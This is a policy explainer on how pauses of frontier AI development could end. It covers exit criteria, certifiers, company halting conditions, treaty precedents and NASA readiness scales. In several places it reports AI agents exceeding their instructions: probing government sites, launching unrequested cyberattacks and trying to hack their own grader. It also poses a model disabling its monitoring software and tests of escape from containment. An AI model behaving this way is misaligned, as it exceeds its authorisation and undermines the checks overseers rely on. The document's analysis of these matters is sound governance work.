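# Defining maturity thresholds that could lift a pause on frontier AI deployment

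## What an AI pause, an exit criterion and a readiness scale are

An AI pause is a halt on building or releasing the most advanced artificial intelligence models. A company can impose one on itself, a government can order one, and several governments could in principle agree on one. Most public debate is about whether to start a pause. Ending one is a separate problem, because somebody has to decide that enough has changed and then convince others, including competitors who want to be sure that nobody restarted early.

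Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and search the web, whereas a chess program only plays chess. In the second half of 2026, the frontier included Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Astra. The group changes every few months, so a rule about "frontier AI" may cover different models at the end of a pause than at the start, unless its drafters fix a list of models or a level of capability.

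### Deployment pauses and development pauses

A deployment pause halts the release or operation of certain AI models, but it may not affect training or internal use. The United States had something close to one in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, then restored access. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access, because officials thought it could do much the same things that had prompted the restrictions on Anthropic.

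A development pause is a halt or cap on training or improving AI models, whether or not they have been released. OpenAI imposed one on itself in September 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser) went beyond their instructions. It was the company's second such halt in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The halt applied only inside the company, and ChatGPT and the service through which other firms use OpenAI's models kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* in the Beijing business daily 北京商报 (2026).

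A government could order the same arrangement for a whole industry. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests enforcing it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside users, which leaves none for training. Companies would keep selling their existing models but stop making better ones.

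The two kinds of pause cut off different evidence, which matters when deciding whether to end one. Under a deployment pause, developers can keep testing a model internally, for example by running simulated attacks against it and letting their own staff use it. But they lose evidence from real use, such as what millions of people ask for, what criminals try, and how the model behaves on systems that nobody thought to simulate. Training can also continue, so the model waiting for release when the pause ends may be much more capable than the last one the public saw.

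Under a development pause, developers can watch existing models in use but learn nothing directly about the next generation, because nobody has built it. How much they lose depends on how well lessons carry over from one generation to the next. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception. He compares studying them to learn about later risks with experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that spending an extra year or two on them could greatly reduce the risk. He may be right, but his argument assumes that the models of 2026 resemble their successors in the ways that matter, which nobody can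 check until those successors exist.

A broadly worded development pause can also stop the testing of existing models. 北京商报 reported that OpenAI's September halt covered evaluation of its latest models as well as training. Such a pause cannot end on the basis of new test results unless it exempts testing.

### How a pause can end

The simplest way to end a pause is to set a date. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a small rule of this type that Anthropic adopted in November 2026. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to improve later models. No one can dispute when the wait is over, but it ends whether or not anyone has learned anything in that time. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until "at least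 January", which sets an earliest date but leaves the actual one open.

A pause can also end by political decision, when whoever has the authority to lift it chooses to, for any reason they find sufficient at the time. Export controls work roughly like this, since officials apply and relax them largely by their own judgement. This discretion lets officials respond to an emergency, or to news that a rival country has not paused. But their reasons for lifting a pause may have little to do with the models. Condon reported that when President Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", he gave the country's lead over China as the reason.

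The remaining possibility is a measured condition, under which the pause ends when a specified test or review gives a specified result. AI companies already use measured conditions to decide when restrictions should begin. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, at this level, the model can use the right tools and access to find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Once a model reaches this level, the framework requires stronger safeguards. To end a pause by measurement, someone would have to write a comparable statement of what must be true before restrictions are lifted.

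In practice these endings mix. A law might set a date for a review, base the review on tests, and leave the final decision to a minister.

### Exit criteria and certifiers

An exit criterion, which some papers call a relaxation condition, is a stated condition that must hold before anyone relaxes or ends a pause. Writing one means saying what to do with the extra time, which Amodei says people should always have asked advocates of a pause.

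Two careful people can apply the condition "until it is safe" to the same facts and reach opposite answers. OpenAI set a condition of this type in September, when it promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, Condon reported. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced on 23 October that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 reports in *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练* that training restarted on 1 October, less than a week after OpenAI announced the halt.

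The decision may well have been sound. But the promise depended on OpenAI's own confidence and named no safeguard, so no outsider could have used it to work out the restart date or to show that the company had moved too early. In the same week as the October announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The September wording doesn't make clear whether that finding should have counted against a restart.

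Suppose the promise had instead read: "Training will resume when an outside team with the same access as employees has spent 30 working days trying to get the model from its test environment onto the open internet, and has failed every time." Two assessors who read the same test log would almost always agree on whether the company had met this criterion. Critics could still say that 30 days is too short, that the team might lack skill, or that escape is only one of several dangers, but they would be disagreeing about something definite.

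Even that wording leaves unclear whether a single address lookup counts as reaching the open internet. Commenting on a proposed US framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that enforcing any part of such a framework depends on defining its terms precisely.

Putting a number in the condition does not by itself solve the problem. Lifland and colleagues suggest a rule under which each company must keep existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, below 1% per month. No instrument measures existential risk, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether the same company meets the limit, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that risk assessment is subjective. The invented 30-day test is cruder and covers far less, but different assessors can apply it the same way.

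An exit criterion also needs a certifier, the person or body that declares it met. This role is distinct from that of the authority that decides to lift the pause, though one organisation can do both jobs, as OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026. Separating them protects the finding from the pressures on the decision, but the certifier may then have little power. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would make a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, however, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran past a deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to finish in time, release would depend on a date instead of a measured condition.

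### Readiness scales

Engineers face a related problem when they decide whether a new technology is ready to use. A manager who wants to put a new sensor on a spacecraft needs to know whether it is ready, and the people who built it tend to think it is. In the 1970s NASA, the US space agency, began to grade technologies on a readiness scale. Its technology readiness level (TRL) runs from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for proven operation. A later scale, the manufacturing readiness level (MRL), rates from 1 to 10 how reliably a factory can make a product at the required rate, quality and cost.

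Readiness scales are an appealing basis for an AI exit criterion because each level refers to something that engineers have demonstrated, so an assessor can ask for the test record instead of an opinion. A graded scale would also let a pause loosen in steps. The upper levels require tests in a relevant environment, meaning conditions that reproduce the important stresses of real use, whereas a promise of "additional safeguards" requires no such tests.

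The comparison may fail on a central point, though, because a readiness rating records whether a technology works, while the people deciding whether to end a pause need to know whether it is safe to release. These questions overlap a good deal for a sensor, but they can have opposite answers for a frontier model. Astra's skill at breaking into well-protected systems counts as very good performance by ordinary engineering standards, and it is also the reason OpenAI required stronger safeguards. Assessors who rated the model itself would therefore give the highest ratings to the models that cause the most concern.

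They could instead rate safeguards, such as a monitoring system or a sealed test environment, by how far anyone has demonstrated that they work under realistic attack. This looks more promising, but someone still has to decide which safeguards belong on the list, and even a full set of well-tested safeguards gives no protection against a danger the list doesn't cover.

An AI system, unlike a fuel pump, may also tamper with its own test, a possibility the designers of the scales had no reason to consider. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI startup Hugging Face. Amodei recounts that the agents also tried to hack into the "grader" that was evaluating their performance. An assessor rating such a system has to establish that its score reflects what it can do rather than tampering.

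### Where things stand in December 2026

No general pause on frontier AI is in force. Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that in August there were no formal agreements even to slow down. The halts since then have been individual companies' decisions about their own models, such as OpenAI's halt in September and Anthropic's delay until January.

The broadest request from inside the industry is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter of 28 July 2026 signed by employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One version has 1,171 names, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The employees argue that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Competition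 keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", which they say the world now lacks.

The signatories want the option of buying time, but their letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. "Pacing" has since become the industry's usual word. Lifland and colleagues define it as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level get developed in a given jurisdiction. A pause is a drastic form of pacing. Some people outside the companies want to go further. More than 50,000 have signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. The AI Safety Newsletter described the statement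 as a call for a moratorium on superintelligence.

The four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development on the same Saturday in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Their leaders are much less keen on stopping. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backs independent auditors and shared standards but says that pacing does not mean stopping innovation (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). In OpenAI's 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but favour limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

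Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a development pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. This condition for starting a pause leaves open what would end one.

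## How existing proposals would end an AI pause

Most plans for an AI pause describe the restrictions at length and the ending in a line or two. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, attributes this to early work's focus on the restrictions, and adds that some people see the lack of an agreed ending as a barrier to any agreement. A usable exit condition needs wording that two honest assessors would apply the same way, and a certifier with the authority to declare it met. Few of the conditions proposed since 2023 have both.

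### Public letters and statements

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter signed in March 2023 by more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers, including Elon Musk, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. That period is easy to check, but it was only a minimum, and the letter named nobody to decide what should happen afterwards. It proposed that developers and outside experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, but did not make finishing them a condition for resuming training. Some supporters have since argued that the pause was always supposed to last until developers could show that their next systems were safe, which is a far more demanding condition. No leading lab paused, so nobody had to decide which condition applied.

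The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The statement, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, sets no end date. The prohibition would last until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build such systems safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in."

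A referendum or a repeated survey could measure public buy-in, if someone set the question and the required share of votes beforehand. Scientific consensus is harder to measure because someone would have to decide which researchers count, and many of the best informed work for companies that want to build the technology. Finke suggests surveying experts in the United States and China about the risks and the most promising remedies, but expects that such a survey would now produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. Assessors would therefore probably agree today that the consensus condition is not met. They would start to disagree once opinion had shifted partway towards consensus, and the statement does not specify who would then decide.

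### Safety thresholds and a draft treaty

*Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes tying the end of a pause to the dangerous capability that triggered it. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They then study the capability, adopt precautions, and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

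This narrows the argument about when to restart. If a model has failed because it helps users design a pathogen, assessors can check whether it still does after the fix. Somebody still has to write the thresholds, and who applies them depends on which version of the scheme developers adopt. Alaga and Schuett described four: a voluntary one that relies on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests every participant's models, and a legal requirement. Of these, the shared auditor most clearly keeps companies from judging whether their own models pass.

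Aaron Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. Finke quotes three of its conditions for loosening the cap: an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that "proceeds with due caution". (Aligning a system means getting it to pursue what its makers intend.)

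Inspectors could confirm that a global project exists, but whether it proceeds with due caution is a matter of opinion, and governments would judge it with their own interests in mind. A country that was behind in AI and content with the cap could keep saying for years that the project wasn't cautious enough.

### A moratorium that Congress would have to end

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, on 25 March 2026, and it went to the Senate commerce committee. Its findings quote both the 2023 letter and the superintelligence statement, but its terms for ending the moratorium don't resemble those in either document.

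Under the bill, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress had passed one or more laws to "ensure" that several conditions were met. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release. AI's economic gains would have to benefit workers, including through policies to prevent job losses. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs and have the consent of affected communities. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

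The last requirement is about as clear as an exit term can be, because a statute either contains such a clause or doesn't. The aims are harder to judge. Two economists could study the same law for years and still disagree about whether it ensures that workers benefit from AI. That might not matter much in practice, because Congress would both certify that the aims had been met and decide whether to lift the moratorium, and a later Congress could repeal the moratorium whether or not they had been met. The aims therefore serve mainly as a public statement of what Sanders thinks Congress should demand in return for lifting the moratorium.

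S. 4214 has one strength as a pause, which is that the moratorium continues if Congress does nothing, whereas a fixed-term moratorium would lapse. But the bill restricts buildings, so companies could keep training new models in the data centres they already have. Only the requirement for federal approval of AI products directly addresses whether a model is safe.

The ban on AI hardware exports would end under a separate condition. The Secretary of Commerce would have to block sales for large-scale AI use to any country without "comparable" laws, a term the bill does not define. Each country could therefore end the ban on itself by passing such laws.

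### Company halting conditions

AI companies have written safety policies that set out when they will hold a model back. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High must have sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical must also have them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An internal group advises the company's leadership, which decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

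In early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if safeguards fell behind the model's capabilities. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a weaker one, to delay development if it judges both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Losing the lead would therefore release the company from the commitment, even if the model had become no safer.

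Anthropic's delays in the autumn of 2026 had somewhat more definite conditions than OpenAI's September promise of "additional safeguards", because Anthropic named the safeguard. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. He said they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". An outsider still can't tell when the pause should end without knowing that standard, for example what share of attacks the classifiers must stop.

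The delay to pre-training has a looser condition for ending, which is Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, was not prompted by a security incident, and is meant mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei said the company could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

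Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and thought companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

Finke thinks an international agreement could draw on company policies but points out a logical gap in them. The policies set necessary conditions for release, meaning that a company won't release a model without certain safeguards. An exit criterion needs sufficient conditions, so that the restriction is lifted once developers have met them. A company that lists ten necessary safeguards can still decide that those ten are enough or that an eleventh is missing.

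### Pacing plans and fixed waits

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues offered the US government four options and recommended working from the simplest towards the most demanding. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. They call it a stopgap until the government has measures in place that would let training resume. The end of the pause would therefore depend on the regulator's readiness. Two assessors could easily agree on whether the new rules were in force, but the models might still be as poorly understood as before.

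The other options allow development to continue under limits. One would require companies to devote at least, say, 70% of their computing power to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research, and to publish the code and results of that research. The government would raise or lower these shares as it measured capabilities, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Another option would let only certain models help with AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The final option is the cap on risk, which Lifland and colleagues think is best in principle and hardest to carry out.

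A later proposal from the same group, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would cap the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their computers, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up something more durable. Like the August stopgap, the cap would end when another policy replaced it.

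In his November 2026 essay, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and pacing. Under his plan, the government could follow a well-defined process to block public releases and internal training or use that presented an "unacceptable risk to the public". CyberScoop reports that he thought the government could slow development either by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research or by stopping them from training and deploying new models until they had developed matching safeguards. He was open to both but preferred the second, because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. He suggested that new legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

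This has the structure of an exit criterion, since it would require a specified level of safety for a specified level of capability, but it does not set either level. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government the power to block models but expects disputed judgement calls under any procedure, because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

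The speed limit is more exact. It would require a company that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is far shorter. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) presents this contrast alongside growing criticism of the company from AI safety researchers.

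A fixed wait gives evaluators time to look for problems, which may be very valuable, but it does not test maturity because it does not specify what they must find. If evaluators discover on day 59 of a 60-day wait that a model has been disabling the software that monitors it, the wait still ends the next day unless someone uses a separate power to extend it. A model that passes every test in the first week must still wait the remaining 53 days. Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait substantially, and the law could add a maturity criterion to this plan by specifying which results should lead to an extension.

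Researchers have judged the waiting period mostly by how much it would delay AI progress. Lifland projects that a 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, would delay full automation of AI research by about 2 months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the rest of its research continues, although Lifland thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer than the model's estimate.

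Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach similar figures for superintelligence, estimating that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the best model already allowed, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so neither independently confirms the other. If the figures are roughly right, the waits would gain much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

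### Exits that depend on rivals

Some pauses would end depending on what competitors do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan in which one leading company stops its research into more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and invites others to follow. If they don't follow, the company resumes training. This exit limits the company's losses. The pause is also much easier to define, because the company can base the definition on its own teams instead of agreeing on one with everyone else.

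Irving also sees a difficulty with a conditional pause. Suppose that after two months one rival has announced a partial halt, another has said it is considering one, and a third has said nothing. To decide whether the pause has failed, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about others' intentions, and Irving doubts that companies tend to do that. He therefore does not think that getting a company to promise a conditional pause is strictly easier than getting it to pause.

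Lifland proposes a similar exit condition for a national pause. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to convince China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The White House would presumably have to decide when talks had failed, and two officials with the same intelligence reports might well disagree. A restart on these terms would reflect the government's judgment that waiting had become more dangerous than resuming, and would give the public no evidence about whether the models had become safer.

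### Treaties and the seven types of condition

Finke's paper is the most systematic attempt so far to compare ways of ending an AI agreement. Finke first reviews nine existing treaties and finds that none has criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its goal. Their exit clauses mainly cover countries that want to leave early.

Several of the treaties ran for fixed terms. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 had a 15-year term that could be extended by five years. The Soviet Union collapsed long before the term was up. A successor, New START, had a ten-year term, which the parties extended by five years. Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended, and the treaty has now expired. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships, had a minimum term of about 14 years, after which any member could end it for everyone by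 giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice after several members had broken the treaty outright or in spirit.

Arms control treaties often let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that it hindered defences against terrorists and hostile states. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not accept its withdrawal as valid. No country has used the withdrawal clauses in the Biological Weapons Convention or the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The nuclear weapons prohibition treaty does not allow a country to leave while it is fighting a war.

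Finke's environmental examples also have withdrawal clauses. The United States has twice used the one in the Paris Agreement on climate change. No member has left the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer or the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The Vienna Convention mainly committed its members to research, and the Montreal Protocol then set binding limits on specific chemicals. Finke finds this two-step design the most useful precedent.

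The lack of success criteria in these treaties may be weak evidence that such criteria are impossible. A ban on biological weapons doesn't need a condition for ending, because nobody expects the weapons to become acceptable. But most people who propose limits on AI eventually want its benefits.

Finke then sets out four properties that a good condition should have. Accuracy means that the condition is met only if developers and governments have dealt with the risks, even when companies with money at stake try to meet it by other means. Verifiability means that it is clear whether the condition has been met and that all parties trust the evidence. Preservation of sovereignty means that a country keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes. Precedent means that something similar has worked before.

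Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes a scenario in which the members of NATO and China agree to cap the computing power used in training, while a few less capable countries stay outside the agreement. In this scenario, governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but they also expect large economic gains from it. No country can switch off another's chips, so a country that cheats mainly risks its reputation. This seems a reason to rank verifiability higher than Finke does, because a government that restarts early under a vague condition can claim to have met it and may lose little reputation.

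Finke grades seven types of condition as follows.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without serious harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single AI project shared by all countries | Medium | High | Low | Low |
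| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the criteria to a later stage | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

An agreement with no exit condition gets a medium grade for accuracy because it could still end if every member consented. It might also continue long after the danger had passed. A fixed time limit is simple, but developers who expect it to lapse can spend the pause preparing for a burst of training the day after it ends, and lobbyists can plan their campaigns around the expiry date.

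The high grade for verifying that no incidents have occurred seems too generous. Finke notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused a harm, and that someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could stage incidents. More importantly, a few years without incidents from restricted models would be weak evidence that unrestricted ones are safe. With a global AI project as the condition, any country whose participation was essential could keep the agreement in force by refusing to join.

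Preparedness is the only type with a high grade for accuracy. It covers technical safety research and society's ability to cope with things like AI-assisted cyberattacks and mass unemployment. A council of experts could judge it, but the governments would have to choose the council's question carefully. If they asked for the overall probability of catastrophe, they might reject the answer because they weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or are more or less cautious.

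Finke sketches several narrower tests that the council could use instead. It could require mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, although many developers regard this as intractable. It could also require a capable model whose outputs researchers can explain completely in terms of intelligible internal concepts, or one that produces no harmful output when well-paid testers attack it for a fixed time.

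That last test is the closest to one an assessor could run now, but a trial of one safeguard system shows that the result can depend on how the test is run. Testers spent a combined 3,000 hours attacking the system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. The system would have met a condition that specified only the first test, despite failing the second. Finke does not recommend any of these tests or consider any of them sufficient on its own.

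Finke instead recommends setting the criteria later. The agreement would last five years, and its members would create a new organisation at the start to propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the members would have to accept them. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Unlike the Vienna Convention, the agreement would impose restrictions from the first day, because AI is developing much faster than ozone depletion did.

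Members could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a frontier training run and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so the members would have time to respond. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

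The plan is clear that the new organisation proposes conditions and the governments accept or refuse them. It postpones the question of whether assessors could agree, because there is nothing yet for them to assess. One weakness is that extending the restrictions beyond five years requires agreement, so a government that wanted them gone could reject every proposed condition and wait for them to expire. Finke's variation would make this harder by letting a chosen subset of members approve the conditions.

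### Whether a pause should have an exit at all

Some people object to writing exit criteria at all. Finke cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who has argued that humanity should never develop certain levels of AI capability. On this view, writing an exit clause means conceding in advance that such systems will one day be acceptable, even though nobody may ever be able to make them safe. Others worry that if a law ends the pause once a test gives a certain result, companies losing money every week will have a strong incentive to produce that result and to press the certifier to accept a doubtful one.

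Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against rules that let a company deploy a model once auditors accept its safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe for its intended use. Westover thinks nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Companies would probably carry on as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

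The reply is that leaving out the criteria doesn't remove the pressure. Companies and governments would instead lobby for an ordinary political decision, with no published standard to judge it by. Finke adds that a country with no plausible way out is less likely to sign an agreement and more likely to break it. Someone who thinks a technology may never be safe can still accept an exit criterion strict enough to stay unmet while the danger lasts. This reply answers Aguirre's objection better than Westover's, because Westover's concerns what auditors can measure today. Westover's objection is a stronger reason to wait before writing the criteria, as Finke recommends, than to never have any.

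Other critics fear that a pause would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a huge flow of investment sustained by its own momentum. A pause would scare off investors and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period of little funding, after which only the slow improvement of computer chips would advance the field. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries less drastically that stopping and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. Leicht prefers adjusting the speed of development, but complains that nobody has settled what "pacing" would mean in practice.

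In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks the risk of a very long stop is low. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it, and she sees no good reason to make a huge sacrifice now to stop later generations from making the choice themselves. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. The investment argument is a reason to think a restart could be slow and expensive, but a much weaker reason to think there would be none, since by wolajacy's own account chips would keep improving. A published exit criterion might also calm investors by letting them estimate when work would resume, although it would not replace the money lost in the meantime.

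Amodei rejects a general pause for different reasons. Besides worrying about authoritarian states, he thinks AI has great benefits and can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind, so only Anthropic can apply this halting condition. The company had gone further in June 2026, when it urged developers to build a verifiable way to slow down or pause together, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The trigger for starting a pause would be AI improving itself faster than society could manage. Amodei prefers to block individual models until their safeguards catch up, in an attempt to get the benefit of a pause without stopping everyone at once.

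The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary and an early pause would help to get one. Westover compares the plan to stop at dangerous models with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, because the brakes may work less well than the driver expected. Thieves could also steal a company's methods before it deployed anything, and governments would have little time to negotiate a last-minute halt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones, but says that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work will keep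 the risks of later systems small.

Amodei answers the charge of complacency by saying that he does want to slow down, enough to get safely through what he calls the most treacherous stretch. But a pause lasting until researchers know "with high confidence" how to build superintelligence safely, as his critic Lifland proposes, requires someone to decide how high the confidence must be and who must have it. Westover concedes that a pause based on safety cases might also last too long and let an adversary get ahead. If Lifland is right about the years required, the exit criterion for an early pause would have to outlast several changes of government in Washington, and officials who had no part in writing it would apply it.

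## How technology readiness levels work and where they came from

NASA engineers faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1970s, when one team developed a new technology and a separate team had to decide whether to build a mission around it. The readiness scale began as a way for developers to tell mission managers how much they had demonstrated. Governments later used the same scale to decide which projects to fund, which is closer to what an AI pause would need.

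### NASA's original scale

NASA has held flight readiness reviews, which resemble a pilot's checks before take-off, since its first space programmes. In 1969, while planning space stations to follow the Apollo Moon landings, the agency considered a similar review for technology to find out whether anyone could build such a station. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) traces the readiness scale to that idea.

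Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, drew up the first scale in 1974. It had seven levels, which NASA did not formally define until 1989, according to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits US federal programmes for Congress.)

Sadin and two colleagues at NASA headquarters published the 1989 definitions. By then the agency had a large stock of technology left over from successful missions, as well as research projects that no mission had asked for. Too many attempts to hand this work over to new missions had failed. Héder recounts that NASA's managers compared the successful handovers with the failures and found that in the successful ones, researchers had kept developing the technology until it was nearly ready to fly. The seven levels replaced four vaguer labels ("basic research", "feasibility", "development" and "demonstration"),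 so a mission manager could see how far a project had got.

The level a technology needed before it could fly depended on the type of technology. Electronic circuits could go on a mission at level 5, after passing ground tests in a simulated environment. A propulsion system needed at least level 6 and preferably level 7, which meant a test in space. Most later users of the scale dropped this distinction, but it would be worth restoring in an exit criterion for AI. Drafters could require a higher level for a safeguard whose failure would be catastrophic than for one with several backups.

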